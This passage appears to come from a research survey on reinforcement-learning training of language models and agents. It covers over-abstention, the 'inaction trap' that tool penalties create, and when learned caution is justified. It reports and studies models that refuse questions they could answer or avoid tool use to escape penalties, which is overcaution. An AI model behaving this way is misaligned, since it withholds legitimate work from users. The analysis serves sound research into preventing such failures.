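Mohamadi and colleagues used the same scoring rule to train Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones.

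The model with λ = 10 almost stopped answering before it recovered. Around step 80 it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the harder ones. These runs had no KL penalty, so that cannot have caused the recovery.

With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. This was over-cautious, because a model that never answers gets 0, while the model trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when scored with λ = 20. It is uncertain whether the λ = 20 model was locked in, because training ended after 312 steps and the λ = 10 model had needed most of that time to recover.

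The effect was milder in a larger model trained on competition maths. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

If a model abstains too often but not always, users can ask it again. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 puzzle model up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, though wrong answers also increased. But a model that answers with a probability of 0.00002 would need about 50,000 attempts on average to produce one answer.

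In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the penalty at λ = 1 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. They also varied the reward for abstaining. The model abstained on 34% of the questions with a reward of 0.5, 24% with a reward of 0 and 15% with a reward of −0.5. A reward of 0 gave the best balance of right and wrong answers.

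Imitation training can also make a model refuse too much. Wei and colleagues trained a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. On school maths problems, which it had not been trained on, this model refused 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. The original model got 83.0% right, and the one trained with the three-way reward got 84.6%. Some of the refusals may have been justified, though, because imitation training cut accuracy to 16.3% even when the training examples contained no refusals.

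### A race between accuracy and abstention

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a way to estimate in advance how large a penalty a model can withstand. If a fraction p of its answers are right before training, answering everything breaks even at

λ* = p / (1 − p)

Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 70.1% of its answers to grade-school maths problems right, so λ* was 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at several penalties. At 0.8 times λ*, it abstained on 3% of the test problems. At 4 times λ*, it abstained on at least 99% of them by the end of both runs, even though the starting model had solved some of those problems in all eight attempts.

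At a penalty of 1.25 times λ*, the model should have lost points by answering, yet it still answered 94% of the problems. It needed to be right 75% of the time to avoid losing points, and training raised its accuracy past that level within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which the model has to become accurate enough before it stops answering. At 4 times λ*, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other, and it stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

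They tested this explanation on another task, where a model had to determine whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. The safe choice was to answer that it did, without proof, for a fixed reward. Answering that it did not follow earned more, but only if the model also gave a valid list of everything that did follow. In a control, the riskier answer was rewarded at random, at the model's starting success rate, regardless of the list's quality. Just below the break-even point, all four models with the real check recovered and all four with random rewards collapsed. Expected rewards were the same at the start, so the first group recovered because improving at the task increased their rewards. They ran no such control for abstention.

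Abstention is also connected with falling entropy. Bottman and Oblomkov note that GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, lowers the probability of correct actions that it does not sample. A model that seldom answers produces few correct answers for the algorithm to reinforce.

The size of the initial loss helps explain why the results differ. The table gives the average score per answer before training, calculated from the reported accuracies. The trivia figure uses the researchers' corrected estimate that about 46% of answers were right.

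| Training run | λ | Accuracy needed | Accuracy at the start | Score per answer | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottman and Oblomkov, maths | 1.87 | 65% | 70% | 0.14 | 3% |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, maths | 2.93 | 75% | 70% | −0.17 | 6% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B without documents | 1 | 50% | 39% | −0.22 | 66% |
| *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, 1.5B trivia | 4.5 | 82% | 46% | −1.97 | Nearly all |
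| Bottman and Oblomkov, maths | 9.36 | 90% | 70% | −2.10 | At least 99% |

The models that stopped answering initially lost about 2 points per answer, roughly ten times as much as the models that kept answering despite losing points. A handful of runs on different tasks cannot establish a cut-off, but a developer can easily calculate the initial loss in points per answer before training.

The third row also complicates one explanation for TruthRL's success. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* suggests that answering every question may not have been a losing policy on TruthRL's training data. Yet without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B was already losing points on the test questions before training. After training, it abstained on 66% of them, and these abstentions were fairly well placed: right answers fell only from 30.6% to 24.9%, while wrong answers fell from 48.1%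 to 8.7%. The model could evidently tell many of its good answers from its bad ones, so the second condition for collapse probably did not hold.

The puzzle model may have had a similar advantage, because it worked through each puzzle before deciding whether to answer. Even at its most cautious, it still produced evidence. Each training step used 256 puzzles with eight attempts at each, and about two thirds of the puzzles were easier, so an answer rate of 3% on those would give about 40 answers per step. But reasoning first does not always prevent a collapse, because the maths model collapsed even though it also gave its decision on the last line of its response.

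The training algorithm can also change the penalty. GRPO takes each response's reward and subtracts the average for a group of responses to the same question. The standard version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the rest are refusals, that answer gets an adjusted score of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever λ is, so the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

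In the two-group example, where 57.5% of answers are right, this would turn the shared push positive once answers became rare. The model would keep giving roughly one answer per group instead of ceasing to answer. However, it would also learn to answer questions it got right only 60% of the time, although the threshold at λ = 4 is 80%. Wei and colleagues already used a penalty of 1, so the division did not change their threshold. The puzzle, maths and 1.5B trivia runs used algorithms without this division.

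### Generous, then cut

If a model has to become accurate before it stops answering, designers can give it more time by starting with a mild penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov call their version "generous, then cut". Designers first train the model under a reward that makes the risky choice worthwhile at its current success rate. They switch to the harsher reward once the model succeeds often enough for the risky choice to be worthwhile under that reward too.

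For abstention, this would mean starting with the penalty λ below p/(1 − p) and raising it to the target once the model's accuracy passes λ/(1 + λ), calculated with the target λ. In the maths example, the designers could start with λ = 1.87 and wait for 75% accuracy before raising it to 2.93. If the target were 9.36, they would have to wait for 90%. Some of the walking robots' schedules also tied the penalties to performance.

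Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on the task with facts and rules, where it worked well. On the harder version, three models that faced the harsh reward from the start soon gave the honest verdict on only 4% to 15% of the statements that did not follow. After 160 steps they had reached 20% to 47%. Three runs that began from a generously trained model never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. All three started from the same model, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable the first phase is.

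The check also mattered in the generous phase. On the easier version, a model trained first with random rewards did not improve its success rate. After the cut, its share of honest verdicts dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%. The model that had trained with the real check stayed at 89% or above.

No one has shown that the schedule prevents excessive abstention, but Bottman and Oblomkov cite a related method, KARL, whose developers found that a fixed three-way reward made early over-abstention persist. KARL therefore has the model explore in one stage and learn when to abstain in another. A mild start will probably produce more wrong answers early in training. These errors matter little if nobody uses the model yet, but a habit of guessing might also be hard to remove later.

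### Reporting confidence instead of refusing

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* proposes removing the option to abstain from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Once training is over, the designers have the system withhold any answer whose confidence is below Chow's threshold. In the two-group example, a well-trained model would report 0.95 for easy questions and 0.2 for hard ones, and a threshold of 0.8 would let through only the easy ones.

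Training pushes the reported confidence c by 2(q − c) on average, where q is the probability that the model's answer is correct. This push does not depend on the probability of answering, so it cannot vanish just because the model has become cautious. If the model reports a confidence of 0.1 on a question it gets right 95% of the time, the average push is 1.7 upward.

The term 2Y rewards correct answers. Without it, a model that got 20% of the hard questions right and reported 20% confidence on each would average 0.84, while a model that deliberately got them all wrong and reported zero confidence would score 1. With the term, the first model averages 1.24 and the second still scores 1.

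In three runs with confidence reports, on the same questions that had led the 1.5B model to stop answering, coverage (the share of answers above the threshold) rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05. The researchers used a small linear predictor to read confidence from the models' internal activity, rather than having the models state it in words. That predictor was the main weakness at 1.5B, since at the start it rejected more than half of the questions that the model could answer.

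This repair lets designers change the threshold without retraining the model. A model trained to abstain directly may need separate training for each penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one maths model on several penalties and stated the current one in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across separately trained models. But direct training may lead to better decisions when it does not collapse. In the same maths experiments, it scored higher at every nonzero penalty than a model that stated its confidence in words and abstained below Chow's threshold.

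Answering every question also takes computing time, which is wasted if the system then discards the answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste with a small network that reads the language model's internal activity as it reasons and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops the response when the estimate falls below a set value. On olympiad problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the system kept only the most promising tenth of its attempts, 64% of the answers were right, compared with 34% for simpler ways of choosing when to abstain.

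## Tool-using agents that avoid penalties by doing nothing

A language model acting as an agent can call tools, for example to run a program, search a database or edit a file. Developers often penalize calls that break a rule or cost too much. The agent can avoid all these penalties by making no calls, much as a question-answering model can avoid wrong answers by abstaining.

### When every attempt fails

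Developers often train these agents with GRPO, which compares the reward for each attempt at a task with the average for its group of attempts. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group.

All-fail groups are common on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will fail all eight attempts in about 66% of groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts at maths problems, and 69% of the groups gave no gradient.

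Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix a bug, and all four fail the final test. If the developers subtract 1 point for editing a file without reading it first, only that penalty can make the attempts' scores differ.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Penalty | Total minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no tool calls | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Reads two files and stops | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Reads a file, edits it and runs the tests | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
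| Edits the right file without reading it | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

The attempt that did nothing gets the same encouragement as the careful one. Over many groups, doing nothing scores better because each tool call is another chance to break a rule. If each call has a 10% chance of a violation, an attempt with ten calls has about a 65% chance of at least one, while an attempt with no calls can't have any. Once the agent does nothing in all four attempts, the scores are equal again and learning stops.

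A smaller penalty may not help, because standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the scores in the table into +0.58 and −1.73. A penalty of 0.01 would give almost exactly the same values.

An agent can also get stuck repeating behavior that is penalized. In *CIGPO* (2026), a model trained with GRPO broke the required output format so often that every attempt in every group received the minimum score of −2. The gradient fell to zero, and the model kept producing garbled text.

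### A penalty with no reward for success

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call an agent's retreat into doing nothing the "inaction trap". Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls for users. Such an agent must follow rules that do not affect whether it succeeds, such as not calling outside business hours, and it cannot replay a failed call millions of times.

Researchers demonstrated this trap with a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote mathematical proofs in the proof checker Lean. When the only signal was a penalty for steps that caused an error, the model's success rate fell to essentially zero on all three seeds. With each of three signals that had no penalty, the model kept succeeding on every seed. With both the penalty and credit for progress, it collapsed on two seeds and reached a perfect success rate on the third.

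If only the penalty counts, a model gets the best possible score by attempting nothing, so its inaction is not lock-in. A success rate of zero could also mean that the model kept trying and failing, so the number of steps it attempted would be better evidence of inaction.

Li and Shi's remedy is to score individual actions as well as the outcome. A program checks each action against fixed rules. It penalizes the tokens of a forbidden action and credits the tokens of a required one, so a single bad command does not count against the whole attempt. The algorithm normalizes these scores separately from the outcome reward.

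They tested this on TerminalBench, where a 4-billion-parameter model ran real shell commands and could do damage such as deleting files or dropping a database. The table shows averages over five seeds.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and path penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

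The agent went from about one violation per productive action to one per 20 productive actions, so it did not reduce violations by becoming passive. But success was so low in both groups that the experiment cannot show whether the penalty would hurt a capable agent. The difference in success was well within the spread between seeds. The full method also rewards good moves, which may explain some of the extra activity.

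Li and Shi acknowledge this problem in another experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter model tried to fix real software bugs and solved almost none. With only an outcome reward, the model stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits, it reached 6.5 on one seed and 11.4 on the other. The penalized behaviour also declined, which the credits alone would not guarantee.

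### Four rules for designing penalties

Li and Shi propose four rules for avoiding the trap:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can check. Do not penalize a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to steer how the agent acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative, such as reading a file before changing it.
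4. Make sure the agent can find the permitted behaviour early in training, and choose a target that it cannot game.

To follow the last rule, they begin training with a few scripted demonstrations of permitted behaviour. Once the agent reliably follows the rules, they phase out the penalties and credits. The walking robots' schedules, by contrast, went from light penalties to heavy ones.

The ablations support using the method's parts together. On a varied set of simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained with penalties but without credits or demonstrations did not reliably succeed while following the rules. Agents trained with the full method did so consistently across five seeds. Removing the credits made learning slower and less stable.

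The case for phasing out the extra signals is weaker. On a file-handling task with four stages, agents that kept the signals throughout training ended up with long, overly compliant episodes, and their final success was lower. In theorem proving, where the extra signal was a credit for progress, phasing it out made no meaningful difference.

Demonstrations mattered most when the agent never tried the necessary action. In one task, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. Every method that used only rewards ended with a success rate of zero, even when the prompt stated the rule. More reward could not have helped, because the agent never did anything that would earn it. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new example.

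The rules also have to fit the task. In a simulated airline customer service task, general rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent inactive within a few training iterations, because it could obey them by never making a risky call. Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures avoided this, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

A penalty also depends on detecting violations accurately. When Li and Shi had the model detect its own violations, it caught all of them but also flagged about 6% of acceptable actions. Agents trained on its judgments never succeeded and still averaged 0.94 violations per episode. An exact rule cut violations to 0.38 but did not reliably produce a useful agent. Average success was 33%, with a spread of 47 percentage points over three seeds, which is what one perfect seed and two complete failures would produce.

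### Negative credit for calls that worked

Training can discourage tool use even when there is no penalty for it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version of GRPO for tasks with several turns that gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the final answer was right. If a tool call works but a later reasoning mistake leads to a wrong answer, training discourages the call along with the mistake.

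The total credit that a group gives to tool calls is

C = (Mσ / N) × (m₊ − m₋)

where M is the number of turns in the group, N is the number of tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards across turns. m₊ and m₋ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect attempts. The credit is negative whenever incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most attempts are correct.

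For example, suppose three correct attempts each take two turns and contain 40 tool-call tokens, or 20 per turn. One incorrect attempt takes four turns and contains 120 tool-call tokens, or 30 per turn. The reward averages 0.6 over the ten turns, so each token gets a credit of +0.82 in the correct attempts and −1.22 in the incorrect one. Before dividing by N, the credits for tool-call tokens add up to +98 across the three correct attempts and −147 in the incorrect one.

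Failed tool calls make this worse. Agents tend to retry after an error, and retries are more common in attempts that end with a wrong answer. The retries make those attempts longer, which gives them more weight in the update, and even the retries that work get negative credit.

The paper's correction, Advantage Projection, computes the average credit of all tool-call tokens in a group. If the average is negative, it raises every tool-call token's credit by enough to bring the average to zero. In the example, the average is −0.20, so the credits become +1.02 and −1.02. Training still favors calls from successful attempts but no longer discourages tool calls overall.

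The full method, TACA, also compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools and keeps training the model on tool calls from earlier correct attempts. It raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, removing any one of the three parts lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

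This problem seems to damage the agent's skill with tools more than it makes the agent avoid them. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model without the correction, its rate of tool use stayed broadly stable, but fewer calls ran successfully and accuracy eventually fell. This may be because most of the tokens in a call are code, and only a few determine whether the agent makes the call. With another algorithm, ReTool, the smaller model did avoid tools, increasingly answering without them.

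Agents also give up after errors. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made an agent's first tool call return an error such as a timeout. A model trained by reinforcement learning on clean examples failed to recover 808 times, and in 47% of those cases it made no further call. Training on tasks with typing errors and misleading tool descriptions cut the failures to 702 and the share without a new call to 34%. The agent gave up about 140 fewer times but made about 34 more wrong calls. This training had not included tool errors, so some persistence seems to carry over from other difficulties. But the experiment does not show that earlier penalties caused the agent to give up.

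### Charging for every call

Some developers penalize tool calls because unnecessary calls waste time and money. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that a uniform penalty can suppress useful exploration on hard questions. They also warn that a strong penalty early in training may lead the agent to avoid tools instead of learning when they help.

Their method, EAPO, makes the charge depend on how difficult the question is for the agent. In each group of 16 attempts, at least two must do without tools, which shows whether the agent needs them. The algorithm then multiplies each attempt's reward by

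d + (1 − d) × exp(−β(c − c_min))

Here d is the share of attempts that failed, c is the number of tool calls in the attempt, and c_min is the fewest tool calls in any correct attempt. β sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero for attempts that use no tools.

With β = 1, a correct attempt that makes two more calls than necessary keeps 89% of its reward if two of the 16 attempts were correct, but only 24% if 14 were. When every attempt fails, d is 1 and the penalty for extra calls disappears, so it cannot trap the agent in inaction.

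A 7-billion-parameter model trained with EAPO averaged about 58 on nine benchmarks, compared with about 54 when trained with GRPO, and made 18% fewer tool calls. The reduction came from questions that required searching for facts, where the average fell from 2.87 calls to 2.08. The number of calls on maths questions hardly changed.

The experiments only partly support the warning about early penalties. Very strong penalties reduced accuracy, but Chen and colleagues did not compare a penalty applied from the start with the same penalty introduced later. Penalties of different strengths gave similar results over roughly the first 25 training steps, as the formula would predict while most attempts are still failing. EAPO also gives extra weight to some tokens, which accounts for part of its gain.

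Using fewer tools can be a reasonable response when tools hurt performance, rather than a sign of excessive caution. *PRIOR* (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a model differently, then gave them the same reinforcement learning. One version began with about four calls per tool-using attempt but soon used tools in fewer than 10% of attempts. Another, which began with about one call per tool-using attempt, kept using them. The two versions had similar final accuracy, and the first did worse with tools than without them.

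### Whether inaction outlasts a corrected reward

An agent trained only on penalties does nothing because doing nothing is the best policy under its reward. To find out whether it is also locked into inaction, developers would have to add the missing outcome reward and keep training the same agent. None of these experiments ran this test on an agent that penalties had made inactive.

Some evidence suggests that habits of tool use can outlast the reward that created them. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first rewarded a model for using image tools and then removed that reward. The model still made about three to five calls per question, while a model trained only for accuracy made about one. A habit of avoiding tools might persist in the same way, but the cases differ because only an agent that uses tools keeps getting evidence about them.

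The closest test of recovery uses an extra reward instead of a penalty. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, with a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Because most early groups contained only failures, dividing by the standard deviation magnified this reward, and cutting its weight to a tenth made no difference. The agents ended up predicting perfectly and completing no tasks. They still used all 50 steps of each episode, so they had retreated into predictable behaviour rather than complete inaction.

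Wang then tried to reverse the collapse. In one run, Wang gradually reduced the weight of the prediction reward to zero. The agent began to collapse around step 57 and did not recover in the last 30 or so steps, when the task reward was almost the only one left. In another, Wang kept the prediction reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation after the agent had been stuck for 70 steps. Success was still zero after 50 more steps. When Wang removed the prediction reward before the collapse began, however, the agent reached 40% success, compared with about 50% for an agent that had never received that reward.

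This resembles lock-in, because a much better policy existed and the agent did not return to it when the reward was nearly correct. But 30 to 50 steps is a short time, given that the language model that had learned to abstain took more than 6,000 steps to start answering again. Wang also ran each recovery attempt only once.

A penalized agent would probably recover slowly too. Suppose it acts in one attempt in a thousand and succeeds in a fifth of those. With eight attempts per group, only about one group in 625 will contain a success, and the outcome reward gives no gradient in the others.

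A direct test would take agents that a penalty had made inactive and train them with both the penalty and the outcome reward. New agents would train under the same combined reward for just as long. If only the new agents learned the task, the early penalties would have locked in the inaction.

Comparing each attempt with a fixed standard instead of the group's average would create a gradient even when every attempt fails. On school maths problems with groups of four, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* found that this raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8%. But if an agent does nothing in all its attempts, the push towards acting would be tiny, because it is proportional to the agent's probability of acting. A demonstration should work better, because imitation pushes hardest towards actions the agent is unlikely to take.

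## When caution learned from early failure is worth keeping

A demonstration, a reset or a lighter penalty may get a cautious agent to act again, but that helps only if the agent was wrong to stop. Another failure in a simulator uses only a little computing time, whereas a surgical robot that cuts an artery harms a patient, and later successful operations cannot undo that harm.

### A test for one more try

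Suppose an agent has given up on an option after a bad start, and a single further try would reveal whether the option is good. Let p be the probability that it is good, g the gain per use compared with the safe alternative, N the number of uses that remain, and L the loss from the try if the option is bad. A good option would bring in gN over the remaining uses. A bad one would cost L once, and the agent would then stop. Another try is therefore worthwhile when

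p·g·N > (1 − p)·L

With p = 0.2, g = 1 and N = 1,000, the left side is 200. The right side is 80 if L is 100, so the agent should try again, but 8,000 if L is 10,000, so it should stay away. The two sides are equal when L is 250. With the same g and N, trying again is worthwhile only if the option has at least a 9% chance of being good when L is 100, or 91% when L is 10,000.

The number of remaining uses, N, matters as much as the loss, L. With L = 100, trying is no longer worthwhile once fewer than 400 uses remain. If 100 robots could all use what one of them learned, N would be 100,000, and trying would be worthwhile even at a loss of 10,000.

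The hardest number to estimate is p. An agent that has learned an exaggerated fear will put its own low estimate into the formula and stay away, so the test cannot correct that fear. Designers need an estimate from another source, such as a simulator, the records of other agents, or an investigation of the first failure.

The test also has three limitations. It assumes that one try settles the matter, which is rarely true when results are noisy. It can also hide the risk of ruin. If 100 different options each pass the test but each carries a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving all 100 tries. L has to include everything the agent could still have earned, which is easy to forget. The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. A delivery company might gain from a faster robot while pedestrians suffer the collisions. A separate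 cost limit suits that case better, because the agent must stay within it regardless of the reward.

### Good learners that quit for good

Noise can make even a perfect decision-maker abandon the better option. Suppose a good option loses 100 points on 30% of tries but still gains 1 point per use on average, while a bad option loses 100 every time. The learner again starts with p = 0.2 and 1,000 uses. The first try is worth making, with an expected net gain of about 60 points. If it results in a loss, the probability that the option is good falls to

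(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.07

Even if the learner could recognise a good option immediately, trying again would now gain at most 70 points on average and would lose 93, so it should quit. As a result, 30% of the learners that face a good option drop it after one try and never return. This is the hot stove effect, even though each of them made the best decision at every step. Economists call it incomplete learning, and Michael Rothschild described it in 1974 for a shop that experiments with its prices.

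An option may also improve after the agent stops trying it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that this step will never come and a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1. At first, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the first, so the best policy includes some early exploration. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it then puts the chance of that action ever giving a reward at only about 1%, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent never tries again, even if the action starts giving 1 at the next step.

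Lock-in therefore does not prove that an agent learned badly. An observer who knows the true payoffs can see a better policy, but the agent may have had no way to find it without risking more than it could expect to gain. To show a fault, researchers would have to compare their agents' quitting rate with that of an ideal learner given the same information. In the noisy example, sensible decisions lead to quitting 30% of the time, but a 60% rate would point to a flaw in the algorithm. The island agent's caution is harder to justify, because its input already contained all the information it needed.

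### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The strongest arguments for lasting caution come from theorists who drop the usual assumption that an agent can recover from anything. Cohen and colleagues study agents that are asymptotically optimal. In every environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent must eventually do almost as well as possible from wherever it has ended up:

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

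Here h is the agent's history so far, V(h) is the value of its policy from that point, and V*(h) is the best achievable value.

An agent that meets this standard can never stop trying things. If it gave up on some course of action, it would do badly in an imaginable environment that matches everything it has seen so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. The standard requires it not to do badly in any environment. But if each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that is below 1% after 500 tries. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will end up either destroyed or incapacitated, where an incapacitated agent has no recognisable opportunity left to destroy itself. Their proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever.

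The obvious objection is that nobody needs an agent that is optimal in every computable environment. The theorem rules out that extreme goal but still allows agents that explore a little and then stop. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth it. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, such as a robot that does its job well behind a safety filter that blocks every fatal action.

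An agent can explore less if someone else already knows what is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give their agent a mentor, who may be a human and who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step:

1. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a share β, such as 95%.
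2. It considers the worst return that any of these models predicts for each policy, and picks the policy with the best worst case.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and estimates what the mentor would earn. If this beats the agent's own worst case by a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor acts instead.

In the long run this agent earns at least as much as its mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. If β is high enough, it will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The probability that it keeps to this is at least

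1 − (1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world. The other constant, c, is the relative weight of a doom model, which matches the truth until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w were 0.1 and c were 0.01, a 99% guarantee would need β = 0.99999.

This caution lasts because no observation can provide evidence against the doom model until the event happens, and the model leads the agent to avoid the event. A learner that has stopped choosing a risky option has the same gap in its data, but Cohen and Hutter create the gap on purpose.

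The drawback is that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. A medical agent of this kind would be unlikely to try a new treatment unless its mentor had tried it first. It can still surpass the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between two actions, and the agent learns to favour the one that gives more reward. The proofs assume that the agent's models include the true one. Running the agent is infeasible unless the set of models is very simple, and the guarantee on reward doesn't cover how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

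In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent has to ask for help. They score the agent by its probability of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Situations may fall into a great many groups, and knowing the right action in one group may not help the agent in any other, so it has to guess in every group it has not asked about.

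Asking does work if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if lessons carry over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues express the second condition as a limit on how much safety an agent can lose by borrowing a lesson. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one,

|safety in x of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

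where K is a constant. Their agent mostly follows a policy it has learned from the mentor. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with no resets. Over T steps, with n numbers describing each situation, the bound on the agent's questions grows roughly as

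T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Leaving out constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10. For the 24 joint angles of the robot hand it would be about 760,000, so the agent would ask on about three steps out of four. The researchers acknowledge that this is barely better than asking every time, and suggest that starting with recorded data could help a lot. Their agent also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of anything unfamiliar, and no such detector exists.

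All of these mentor-based designs also need a mentor who is available and safe. A more basic limitation for the question of early failure is that Plaut and colleagues leave out learning from harm that an agent survives, such as their example of a person who becomes careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their theory therefore supports caution about unfamiliar actions when a mistake could be final, but it gives much less support for continuing to avoid something because it once went badly, particularly if the failure was survivable.

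### What needless caution costs

An agent can give up reward without becoming any safer. In the robot-arm task that Bethell and colleagues used, the agent with a uniformly pessimistic safety critic earned less reward than the agent with their own critic and had a higher average cost (3.91 compared with 3.20), though its results varied a great deal.

A language model is too cautious when it refuses questions it could have answered correctly. Refusing is useful when the answer would probably be wrong. But in 2025 Wei and colleagues trained a model to imitate "I don't know", and it refused so often that, on at least 74% of school maths problems, it must have refused where the original model had answered correctly. This does not show that early failure makes chat models refuse, because the model learned to refuse from examples rather than penalties, and the experiment did not vary when those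 examples appeared in training.

Hesitation can itself be dangerous. If a car stops in a fast lane because it is unsure whether to merge, another car may hit it from behind. Designers can account for this in the retry test by measuring g against the actual harm of hesitating, rather than assuming that hesitating is harmless. In the example with L = 10,000, trying becomes worthwhile once acting well gains more than 40 points per use over hesitating. Some training environments, such as the island, have no penalty for waiting.

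Caution can also outlast the conditions that caused it. Suppose an agent knows that an option is bad, but there is a 0.1% chance in each round that it will become good and stay good. With 1,000 rounds to go and L = 100, the agent should avoid the option at first. After slightly more than 100 rounds, the chance that the option has improved passes 10%, and a retry has a positive expected value. With L = 10,000, the agent would need to be more than 90% confident that the option had improved, which would take over 2,000 rounds, so it should avoid the option for the whole run. Caution should therefore expire when the possible loss is small, but may reasonably last when the loss is severe. Ordinary Q-learning does not distinguish between these cases, because its low estimates do not fade with time.

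### Keeping caution open to evidence

Designers can keep caution revisable by storing the permanent rules outside the learned policy, in a safety filter that they can alter when conditions change. But adding the filter only after training can hurt performance. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) describe a small drone that followed its path poorly because its policy had never learned to work with the filter. Training with the filter in place made the flight smoother and more accurate. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction, proportional to the square of its size, to discourage the policy from relying on the filter. If designers later loosened the filter, though, a policy trained this way might keep avoiding the old boundary until something led it to test that boundary.

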